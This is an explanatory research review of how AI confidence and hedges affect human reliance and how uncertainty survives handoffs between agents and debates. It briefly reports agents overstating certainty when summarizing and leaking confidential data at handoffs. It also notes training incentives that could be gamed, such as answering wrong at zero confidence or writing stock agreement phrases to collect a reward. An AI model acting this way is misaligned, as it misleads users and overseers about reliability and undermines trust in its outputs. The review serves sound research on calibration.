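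By contrast, the diagram hardly changed agreement, but people checked less. Link clicks fell from about 56 to 32 per 100 questions, and web searches fell from 34 to 25. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarized all the key information. The diagram seems to have replaced outside checking without reassuring people, who were less sure of their own answers than people without marks.

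Less checking isn't necessarily worse if the checks are better targeted, and the diagram may have had that effect. People who saw it searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while the researchers found no such difference in the group without marks. But none of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 64.6% with the diagram and 65.7% without marks.

The experiment compares three plausible products but can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how they estimated uncertainty. GPT-4o mini wrote its own figures for the whole answer and the arguments, while the marks on words came from token probabilities. The experiment does show that an uncertainty display can increase agreement or reduce checking. A developer who measured only whether people liked the display would miss both effects.

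### What a well-placed hedge is worth

In most of these experiments, the uncertainty signals were random or of doubtful quality. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, by Christian Poelitz, Finale Doshi-Velez and Siân Lindley, compares hedges placed exactly on errors with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty.

In the puzzle, a human sees the target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place. In the original recordings, the human couldn't see the AI's board. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the human's side and said whether they would accept the AI's latest move, undo it, ask about it or give clearer instructions. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece in 36% of these moves.

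| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges placed on errors | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the AI's original messages, people accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. A precise description of the piece lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without lowering acceptance of right ones, although it didn't make the AI sound less confident. People could find errors themselves by comparing the description with what they had asked for.

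For the group with hedges on errors, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants in this group accepted the hedged moves 34% of the time, compared with 59% for participants who saw the same moves with a description but no hedge. Overall, the group with hedges on errors told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

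No deployed system could place hedges this way, because it would need to know the right answers. The researchers therefore tested a version that hedged whenever GPT-4.1 spread its stated probabilities widely over the available pieces. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong. That is barely better than hedging at random, since 64% of all moves were wrong.

These hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 13 correct moves that were hedged by mistake, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. The researchers didn't test this drop separately, and the sample is small, but it suggests that misplaced hedges can lead people to reject many correct moves.

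These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate hedges need to be. Let $w$ be the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs $L$ times as much as rejecting a right one. A hedge lowers acceptance by 16 points if the answer is wrong and by 38 points if it is right, so hedging is worthwhile when

$$16\,w\,L > 38\,(1-w).$$

If both mistakes are equally bad ($L = 1$), about 70% of the hedged answers must be wrong. Almost exactly that share of GPT-4.1's hedged answers were wrong.

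The confidence signals in ordinary question answering would often fall short of that level. If the model in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, described earlier, hedged its least confident answers instead of withholding them, only about 37% of the hedged answers would be wrong at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 51% at 0.85. Given the reactions measured in the puzzle, hedging would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did about four times as much harm as a needless rejection at the lower AUROC, or a little over twice as much at the higher one.

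That is easily true of drug doses but probably not of film trivia. A developer could also make the AI hedge fewer answers. A larger share of the hedged answers would then be wrong, but more errors would go unhedged. How much harm it does to reject a right answer also depends on what people do next. In the puzzle, they might only ask the AI to explain its choice, which takes a few seconds.

The participants judged recordings, and their choices did not affect the puzzle. People in a live task might become impatient with hedges or learn which ones to ignore. The AI in the study was also wrong more often than most real AI systems, so the percentages may not apply to a more accurate assistant.

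### Why changed trust may not improve decisions

Even a perfectly calibrated display can leave decisions no better. Suppose people accept the AI's confident answers and use their own judgment whenever its confidence is low. Let $s$ be the share of questions with low confidence, $a$ the AI's accuracy on those questions, and $h$ people's own accuracy on them. Compared with accepting every answer, overall accuracy changes by

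$$s\,(h-a).$$

If 30% of the AI's answers are marked low-confidence and 40% of those are right, people who would get 60% of the same questions right raise their overall accuracy by 6 percentage points when they answer those questions themselves. People who would get only 30% right lower their accuracy by 3 points, even though the display correctly marked which answers to doubt.

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence helped people judge when the model was likely to be wrong, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they had no better answer to give. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

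Earlier research on simpler AI systems found the same limit. According to Poelitz and colleagues, a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues found that people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve because they did poorly on the same cases as the AI. Kim and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which showing numerical confidence helped people judge the sentiment of texts and answer questions. Both results are consistent with the formula, since a display helps more when people do well on the cases where the AI does poorly. The formula also fits the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, whose participants could search the web when they doubted the AI.

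People may also give too little weight to a reliable AI's predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its prediction raised their accuracy, but only to 49.8%. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they would have done far better by accepting every prediction.

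The explanation then left accuracy at 48.8%, even though people had become more confident in their answers. The more confident they had been before seeing the AI's prediction, the less likely they were to adopt one that contradicted them. People's confidence in themselves, which may be no better calibrated, can therefore limit the effect of a confidence display. Judging from the published statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

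An AI's confidence can also affect people's confidence more than their choices. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Whether the AI's advice was right affected their confidence less. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI, and the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers.

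### Explanations and false trust

Explanations are another way to help people judge an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on high school graduates. The problems came from India's engineering entrance exam and were too hard for most participants to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

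| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument is the clearest case of persuasion, because it made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

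Their own figures don't fully support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it carried useful information. The summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, both by smaller amounts. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with both the full reasoning and the two-sided arguments.

The researchers define false trust as the share of answers people judged to be right that were actually wrong. It was highest when participants saw only the answer (47.3%), compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument and 40.9% for the two-sided ones. The researchers attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but it contradicts their claim that explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation. Each format had only 25 participants, so differences this small could easily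 be due to chance.

The two-sided format is still worth testing on more people because it gives reasons for doubt. Like the description of the puzzle piece in the study by Poelitz and colleagues, it gives people something to compare with what they already know, which a bare "60%" does not.

### Learning what a score is worth

People can also learn from experience how far to trust a particular AI's confidence. According to Poelitz and colleagues, a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's stated confidence influenced people's beliefs about its answers, but the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people repeatedly judged whether an AI was right, saw its confidence each time, and learned from feedback to adjust for how reliable that confidence was.

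This suggests that users could eventually correct for an assistant that reports 95% confidence when it is right 75% of the time. But the researchers made the task easy to learn. An ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to judge correctly whether its decisions were right or wrong 97% of the time, and real models provide much weaker signals. Participants also had regular feedback, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a snake plant may not see the results for weeks, and may not connect a problem with the advice.

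## Does uncertainty survive when one AI agent passes a claim to another?

Uncertainty usually doesn't survive unless a developer has built a way to pass it on. Most agents send only their final output, such as a search query or a sentence, with no sign of how close they came to choosing something else. Doubt expressed in words can survive a handoff, but models often drop hedges when they rewrite text. In an experiment that sent a full record with each claim, the claims changed far less, although the test was easy.

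### How doubt disappears at a handoff

A handoff is the point at which one agent or program passes a claim or decision to the next. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must choose one of three search queries. The agent might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 if it is sure, or 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 if it is nearly undecided. The software sends only the most probable query, so the search tool receives the same text in both cases.

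In symbols, let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the two sets of probabilities and $\Phi$ the rule that picks the top query. Then

$$\pi_1 \neq \pi_2 \quad\text{but}\quad \Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2).$$

Any estimate of uncertainty that the receiver computes from the query alone must therefore be the same in both cases, even though the two sets differ widely in entropy, or spread. The first set has an entropy of about 0.33 bits, and the second has 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three options.

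Shi and colleagues call the result "confidence laundering". A later agent can easily treat a well-formed query or a complete database field as reliable because it looks ready to use. In one illustration, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, so the next agent has no reason to look for a second composer.

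Losing some of the uncertainty is harmless. If all three queries would find the right page, it doesn't matter that the first agent was unsure which to choose. The receiving agent can also look for problems itself, such as a weak source or two conflicting results, but it then has to repeat part of the earlier work without knowing where the first agent was uncertain.

### Five steps at 95%

Suppose a research assistant works out George Harrison's age at the release of *Wonderwall Music* in five steps. It finds the right article, extracts his birth date, extracts the release date, calculates the age and writes the sentence. If each step is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent and the answer needs all five steps, the chance that everything went right is

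$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

The final sentence reads the same whether every step was well supported or one was a guess. If the last agent reports only its confidence in its own step, it labels the answer 95%, which is 18 points too high.

Errors in real systems are rarely independent. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors are correlated across steps because each step builds on the agent's own earlier output. All five steps would succeed 95% of the time if they always failed on the same questions, and 75% of the time if their failures never coincided, so 77% is close to the worst case. But if the developer measured each step's 95% only on runs where every earlier step had succeeded, 77% is exact, whether or not the errors are independent.

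The last agent can report the 77% only if it receives either the confidence of every earlier step or a combined figure for them. According to the survey, a score for the final step also comes too late to show where a problem arose. A low score at the end wouldn't show whether the birth date or the subtraction caused it.

### How much uncertainty can a message carry?

Shi and colleagues tested four kinds of message that a model could pass on. They gave Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, a web search tool and 600 questions from HotpotQA, and had it answer each question 20 times. If the answers differed widely in meaning, they labeled the model as uncertain about that question. They then tested whether a separate classifier could recover that label from the message.

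| What the classifier received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The model's hidden states, meaning its internal activations, were clearly the most informative message, while the answer alone was not much better than chance. HotpotQA's own difficulty ratings wouldn't have helped, because the model was uncertain about 78% of the easy questions and 77% of the hard ones.

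The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Across the three difficulty levels, the model was uncertain about 79% of the questions. If the classifier used the same labels, it could have matched its accuracy on written descriptions by guessing "uncertain" every time.

The experiment is also weaker evidence against plain scores than it seems. The researchers derived the labels from a number, the entropy of the 20 answers. If the first agent had sent that number, the classifier could have recovered the labels almost perfectly, but computing it requires generating 20 answers. The agent could use less computation by running a small probe on its own hidden states and sending the result as an ordinary score. Shi and colleagues object that this again compresses the signal into one number, but one number would have been enough for this task. The result therefore mainly shows that the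 particular score they sent was poor.

The classifier had no task of its own, so the table measures only how much information reached it. In a separate comparison of several models, Shi and colleagues found that adding an uncertainty signal made the receiving model less overconfident in every case, though their text doesn't say by how much. A receiver can also become less overconfident by doubting everything, which wouldn't help it find the errors.

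### Internal states or plain scores?

The argument for passing hidden states is that a confidence score doesn't show why an agent is uncertain. A score of 0.6 could result from an ambiguous question, in which case the next agent should ask the user, or from thin search results, in which case it should search again. Hidden states may preserve that difference, along with information about the answers the first agent rejected.

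*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, tests this on agents that answer questions. One agent answered from private evidence and passed a message to a receiver, which then saw new public evidence and could change the answer. Both agents used Qwen3-8B. The table shows the share of correct answers on four question sets, calculated from the published counts.

| | BoolQ | StrategyQA | MMLU mathematics | HotpotQA |
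|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's answer | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
| After a handoff with probabilities only | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| After a handoff with a short text summary | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| After a handoff with probabilities and hidden states | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

Hidden states gave the best result on every set, but a summary of only 128 tokens came close. Over all 2,306 questions, the receiver gained 203 right answers with hidden states, 168 with a summary, and 77 with only probabilities. Part of the shortfall with only probabilities came from the receiver's design, since another receiver that also had no hidden states but processed the probabilities and new evidence differently gained 128.

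It's unclear how much of the advantage comes from conveying uncertainty. Unlike the probabilities, the summary and the hidden states carried content from the private evidence. A receiver that has more facts will correct more errors, even if it gets no information about the first agent's uncertainty.

Hidden states also have practical drawbacks. The *LProp* paper acknowledges that they require access to the model's internals and that a receiver trained on one model's states can't simply use another's. Changing the model may mean retraining the receiver. The major commercial interfaces are withdrawing even token probabilities, as described earlier, so a company that combines models from several providers has no realistic way to send hidden states between them. A person also can't read hidden states in a log after something has gone wrong.

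The method used fewer tokens than the four rival methods in all eight settings, averaging 61% fewer than the one that stores explanations as text and reflects on them. But those figures compare complete systems, and a 128-token note adds few tokens.

A plain score works with any model, and people can read it. For most systems, the best choice is probably a score with a short written reason, such as "two composers are credited; I assumed Zimmer". Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary to hidden states when people need to inspect them. But a written reason is useful only if later agents keep it, and they often rewrite what they receive.

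### Do summaries and rewrites remove hedges?

Models tend to make text sound more certain when they rewrite it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured this in scientific and medical texts. In one example, Qwen3-8B turned a tentative reading of a medical scan into a definite finding. When models rewrote scientific texts repeatedly, most of the increase in certainty came in the first rewrite. In medical texts, certainty kept increasing in later rewrites, so a chain of agents could overstate a claim more than a single agent would. The paper also cites earlier research in which human writers stated about 30% of scientific findings more strongly when passing them on in the media.

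Summaries can also drop the limits on a claim, for example by turning "worked in this group of patients" into "works". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models overgeneralized even when prompted to be accurate.

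The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalization that human summaries had. Odds aren't probabilities, so this isn't quite "five times more likely", as the paper puts it. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralized, for example, about 35% of the models' summaries would.

Longer chains seem to lose hedges early. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), language models passed a text along 100 times. Places, organizations and central figures survived, while hedges, quotations and qualifications quickly disappeared. A budget that was "likely to increase" could become one that was going to increase. The researchers then asked a model to present the final text to a human reader, but this restored almost none of what was lost, because the model had only the final text to work from.

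How much information a chain of models loses depends on their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which models had passed on messages with little distortion, and attributed this to an instruction to be as accurate as possible. Developers can give the same instruction, although Peters and Chin-Yee's results suggest that it doesn't always work.

Hedges can also become more common. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) found that telling a writing agent to revise its report made the final version more hedged than the first draft. Those hedges may have had little to do with the original doubts. The study counted words from a list, and that count doesn't show whether a caution is justified or evasive.

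*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) tested whether summarizing affects a later judgment. One model summarized the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos, and another classified each video as real or fake. The second model mistook 1 of the 64 fake videos for real when it was given full transcripts, and 32 when it was given summaries.

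Lost hedges are only part of the explanation. The summaries contained far fewer conversational hedges, such as "maybe" and "I feel that", but more formal ones, such as "it is considered that", and fewer words expressing certainty. When software instead copied out medical sentences word for word, hedging hardly changed, yet the judge still mistook 9 fake videos for real. The judge was also more likely to call any video real when it read summaries, so it got 8 of the 10 real ones right, compared with 4 from the full transcripts. The summaries seem to have made both real and fake videos look more respectable.

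*Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested a related label, a note that some information is confidential. When a handoff contained sensitive information without such a note, a GPT model leaked it in 48 of 48 tests and a DeepSeek model in 37. With an explicit note, the GPT model leaked it in 2 tests and the DeepSeek model in 1. The vague phrase "use discretion" made little difference, with 44 and 38 leaks respectively. The agents rarely added a missing restriction themselves. If warnings about uncertainty work similarly, a note identifying the specific weak point should be more useful than a general "this may be wrong".

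### Do errors grow along the chain?

Adding agents to a chain doesn't necessarily increase errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. They split each response into claims, compared these with reference facts, and calculated a hallucination score from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, this score fell from 0.422 for the first response to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

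A hallucination score can fall because agents remove good material along with bad. Researchers who followed individual claims from one agent to the next classified 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as less wrong than before and 21.3% as errors that persisted. Another 7.3% got worse, 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% had been right until an agent wrongly changed them. A blander answer has fewer claims to get wrong, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that the agents found the truth.

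Much of the improvement also seems to come from which model answered last. According to the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The researchers also compared all six orders. The two orders that ended with Llama had the lowest final scores (0.263 and 0.271, where lower is better), and the two that ended with GPT-5.3 had the highest (0.326 and 0.338). GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first, so seeing other agents' responses helped it somewhat.

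Each agent in these chains received the original question and all earlier responses, so it could answer the question anew. But later agents in a business pipeline may see only the previous agent's output. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted false figures at the first stage of pipelines that had no checks at handoffs. The figures went into calculations, then into prose, and finally into conclusions that an editing agent approved. The chance that an error escaped was 24.6% at the first boundary and 48.3% at the second. This makes sense, because a wrong number is easiest to check while it is next to its source. Once the number has been turned into a phrase like "sales grew strongly", a checker has to work backward to find it.

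Neither experiment tracked stated confidence. A chain can therefore correct many claims and still present the remaining errors as firmly as everything else.

### Sending a record with each claim

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) is the most direct test of a remedy. Cao and Dou took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. They passed each claim through five agents in turn. Each agent wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none received any new evidence.

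In the text-only version, each agent received just the previous agent's summary. In the other version, it received a record with the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of earlier handoffs, and returned the same fields. This record is a simpler form of the claim record described earlier. The researchers used five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used one model throughout, and others used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order. Each claim went through every chain three times.

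A separate model checked whether each summary implied the original claim and whether the original implied the summary. If both were true, the claim had kept its meaning. If only the summary implied the original, an agent had added something. The table shows the state of the claims after the fifth agent.

| | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
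|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its meaning | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Gained information | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Kept only part of its meaning | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost its meaning | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

With text alone, most of the distortion happened at particular handoffs. In the single-model chains, the first agent changed a quarter of the claims, and the other four together changed only another 12%. In the mixed chains, 79% of the claims kept their meaning after Llama, but only 42% did after Mistral. Since the order of the models never changed, the experiment can't show whether mixing models is harmful in general or whether Mistral was just worse at preserving claims.

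Changing a claim can improve it. If an agent rewrote an unsupported claim as "there is no evidence for this", the comparison would probably count that as a change, even though the new version is more honest. Cao and Dou acknowledge that contradicting an unsupported claim doesn't make a summary false.

The records survived less well than the claims. Cao and Dou counted a record as preserved if the response had the right format and the agent had kept the status, source, evidence and history it received. In the mixed chains, the share of records preserved was at least 99.67% for the first three agents, fell to 64.60% at Mistral and returned to 99.93% at Granite. But they checked each agent only against what it had received, so Granite could score well by passing on records that were already incomplete. At most 64.6% of the claims had a complete record at every stage. In the single-model chains,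 between 84% and 94% of the records passed at each stage. Between 52% and 84% passed at all five, depending on whether the failures affected the same claims.

It's also uncertain which part of the record protected the claims. Cao and Dou didn't remove the source, the evidence or the history one at a time, and they didn't test a version with the same fields but no information about support. The format alone may explain much of the result. An agent that receives a "claim" field and has to return one can copy it, whereas an agent asked to summarize a paragraph will write something new. In the mixed chains with records, the measured difference in meaning was 0.000 for the first three agents, which suggests that they copied the text almost word for word.

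Developers often want an agent to copy a claim's record unchanged at a handoff, and a fixed field is an easy way to do that. But agents in real systems also have to combine claims, draw conclusions and write reports, and copying can't preserve a record through those steps. If an agent calculates Harrison's age from two dates, the new claim needs a new record, and someone has to decide how the doubts about the dates affect it.

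The claims also all had the same support status, so the test can't show whether agents would keep solid and doubtful claims apart in a mixed batch. Larger models would probably copy more reliably, and might also change less when they have only text. Cao and Dou measured only whether the label arrived. No agent in their experiment had to use it to make a decision, and an agent can return "unsupported" in the right field and still write its report as if the claim were true.

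## Do receiving agents and programs give a stated confidence the right weight?

Receiving agents and programs often give a stated confidence the wrong weight. A score that reaches the receiver is useful only if it changes what the receiver does by the right amount. When agents debate a question, their scores are usually so high and so alike that they barely indicate who is right. Training agents to state and use confidence has raised accuracy by a point or two. Programs that act when a score is above a fixed threshold, however, follow the score exactly, so an inflated score leads directly to bad actions.

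### Confidence scores in debates

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. Software then usually takes the most common answer. Confidence scores could help by letting unsure agents defer to sure ones, but only if the sure agents are more likely to be right.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, built teams of ten copies of one small model (7 or 8 billion parameters). The agents gave a first answer, then revised it over two rounds. In each round, every agent received the other nine agents' answers, shortened reasoning and confidence scores from 0 to 100, with the most confident agent listed first. In a control condition, agents received the same request to reconsider, but with only their own earlier answer.

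The worst result came from Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. After the debate, the agents' average confidence was 98.1, but only 14.4% of their answers were right. Agents that reconsidered alone had an average confidence of 97.9 and were right 37.3% of the time. Reading the other agents' reasoning cut the model's accuracy by more than half but barely changed its confidence.

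Debate also weakened the link between confidence and correctness. The table shows average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones, in points. MMLU-Hard is a set of difficult college and professional exam questions.

| | After debate | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 7.4 | 9.3 |
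| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The difference was smaller after debate in all six cases, but it was small to begin with. An agent could have ignored the first-round scores and lost almost no information, because between 79% and 96% of them, depending on the model, were exactly 100. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten agents gave the same score.

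The agents mostly followed the majority instead. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time, and the first-listed agent's answer 79.1% of the time. These were often the same answer, so the two figures can't fully separate the effect of the majority from the effect of being listed first. Following the majority didn't help, since the Qwen teams got 60.7% of these questions right after debating and 66.7% after reconsidering alone. Because the confidence scores were so uninformative, the experiment doesn't show whether agents would make good use of better ones.

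### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that better confidence scores would not be enough, because agents might ignore or misread them. They start from a mathematical model of debate by Choi and colleagues, in which each agent has some belief in the right answer and adds one count for every answer it reads. If each agent has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, then on average 60% of the answers it reads will be right, and its belief stays at 60%. In this model, debate among identical agents neither helps nor hurts on average.

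The result changes if agents count each answer in proportion to its confidence. The new belief is then a weighted average of the old one and $q$, the share of the total confidence that belongs to right answers:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,q,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the old belief. Suppose 60% of the answers are right, with an average confidence of 0.9, and the wrong ones average 0.6. Then

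$$q = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.69,$$

so belief in the right answer tends to rise with each round. With the first-round averages that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured for Qwen, 99.1 on right answers and 97.6 on wrong ones, $q$ would be only 0.604, and debate would gain almost nothing.

The proof assumes that agents weight answers by confidence. To get real models to do so, Zhu and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first is for stating confidence accurately. An agent gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software converts to a value $w$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is proportional to

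$$r_{\text{conf}} = z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w),$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule.

The second reward applies when an agent revises its answer after reading the others' answers, reasoning and confidence:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \lambda_1 z + \lambda_2\,r_{\text{conf}}.$$

The weights were 10 for correctness and 3 for confidence. As explained earlier, an agent can raise its logarithmic score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The heavy weight on correctness makes that much less rewarding. The second reward does not include the other agents' scores, so an agent gains from using them only if doing so leads it to the right answer more often.

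The agents soon learned to skip any discussion of each other's reasoning or confidence and write only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a reward for phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". This gets agents to mention each other, but an agent can write "skeptical" without weighing the others' reasoning or confidence.

Training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to state confidence made their scores more informative. On hard questions, AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama and from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy (ECE) fell from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama and from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen, so the scores were still off by about 15 to 17 percentage points.

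The main experiment ran five copies of one model for five rounds. Some versions began with a "diverse start", in which software sampled ten answers and picked five that differed as much as possible. The table shows average accuracy over six question sets, calculated from the published results.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
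| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Diverse start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Diverse start, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse start and confidence training | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Comparing the two trained versions with a diverse start best isolates the effect of confidence. Rewarding confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The version with the confidence reward led in 15 of the 16 published comparisons, but six of those leads were under one point. Some comparisons overlap because two of the question sets are parts of a third.

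In another test, Zhu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen agents the first-round answers from an ordinary debate. These agents corrected more of the wrong answers and kept more of the right ones, so the gain doesn't depend on better first-round answers. The agents may have learned to rely on other agents' confident answers, or learned when to rely on their own. Shuffling the confidence scores among the agents would show which, since accuracy should fall only if they use each other's scores.

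The practical gain is also modest, since the full method beat a majority vote by about 2 points but needs five answers from each agent instead of one. Both models are small, and larger ones might use another agent's confidence sensibly without special training.

### Calibrating scores before the agents see them

Correcting models' confidence scores takes less work than changing the models themselves. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The two models answered separately, then took turns in two rounds of debate. Each received the other's confidence score, and when the score came from token probabilities, the prompt included an instruction to pay special attention to it. If the models still disagreed after the debate, the more confident model's answer became the final answer.

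Debates that showed stated confidence, even uncorrected, were more accurate than debates without it in seven of eight combinations of partner and question set, by 2.4 points on average. Part of this gain probably comes from how the final answer was chosen, since the debates without confidence settled disagreements at random. But the individual models' answers also improved. On one set of reasoning problems, Llama's final answers were right 69.3% of the time without confidence and 75.0% with corrected stated confidence.

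Calibrating the scores did not consistently add to this. Lin and Hooi tried Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of similar scores. In their published results, Platt scaling beat uncorrected scores in 12 of 16 comparisons, and its average gain across all 16 was 1.4 points. Histogram binning did worse than uncorrected scores in 11 of the 16.

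The reason may be that a debate depends on the two models' scores being comparable, and correcting each model separately doesn't guarantee that they are. If one model always states 95% and the other always states 75%, the first will win every disagreement, whichever is right. Lin and Hooi counted how often the correct model had the higher score when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed about exam questions from MMLU. With uncorrected token probabilities, the correct model scored higher in 61% of disagreements before the debate but only 27% after one round, which is worse than chance. With Platt scaling, the figures were 67% and 57%, and final accuracy was 83.5% instead of 80.1%. Histogram binning seems to have made results worse on another question set by pushing GPT-4o-mini's scores far below Phi-4's, even when GPT-4o-mini was right.

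### Combining two scores

Software can also combine the scores itself. Suppose two agents each give the same claim a confidence of 80%, which means odds of 4 to 1. If the claim was as likely to be true as false before either agent looked at it, and the agents' errors are independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. For any two scores $c_1$ and $c_2$, the combined confidence is

$$\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1c_2+(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}.$$

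The even starting odds matter because if 80% of claims of this kind are true anyway, a score of 80% adds no information, and combining two such scores should still give 80%.

Whether the agents' evidence is independent matters just as much. If both agents read the same unreliable web page, or are copies of one model with the same misconception, the second agent only repeats the first one's evidence, so the combined confidence should stay near 80%. Averaging doesn't account for independence, because it would give 80% both in this case and if the agents had checked the claim in separate, reliable sources.

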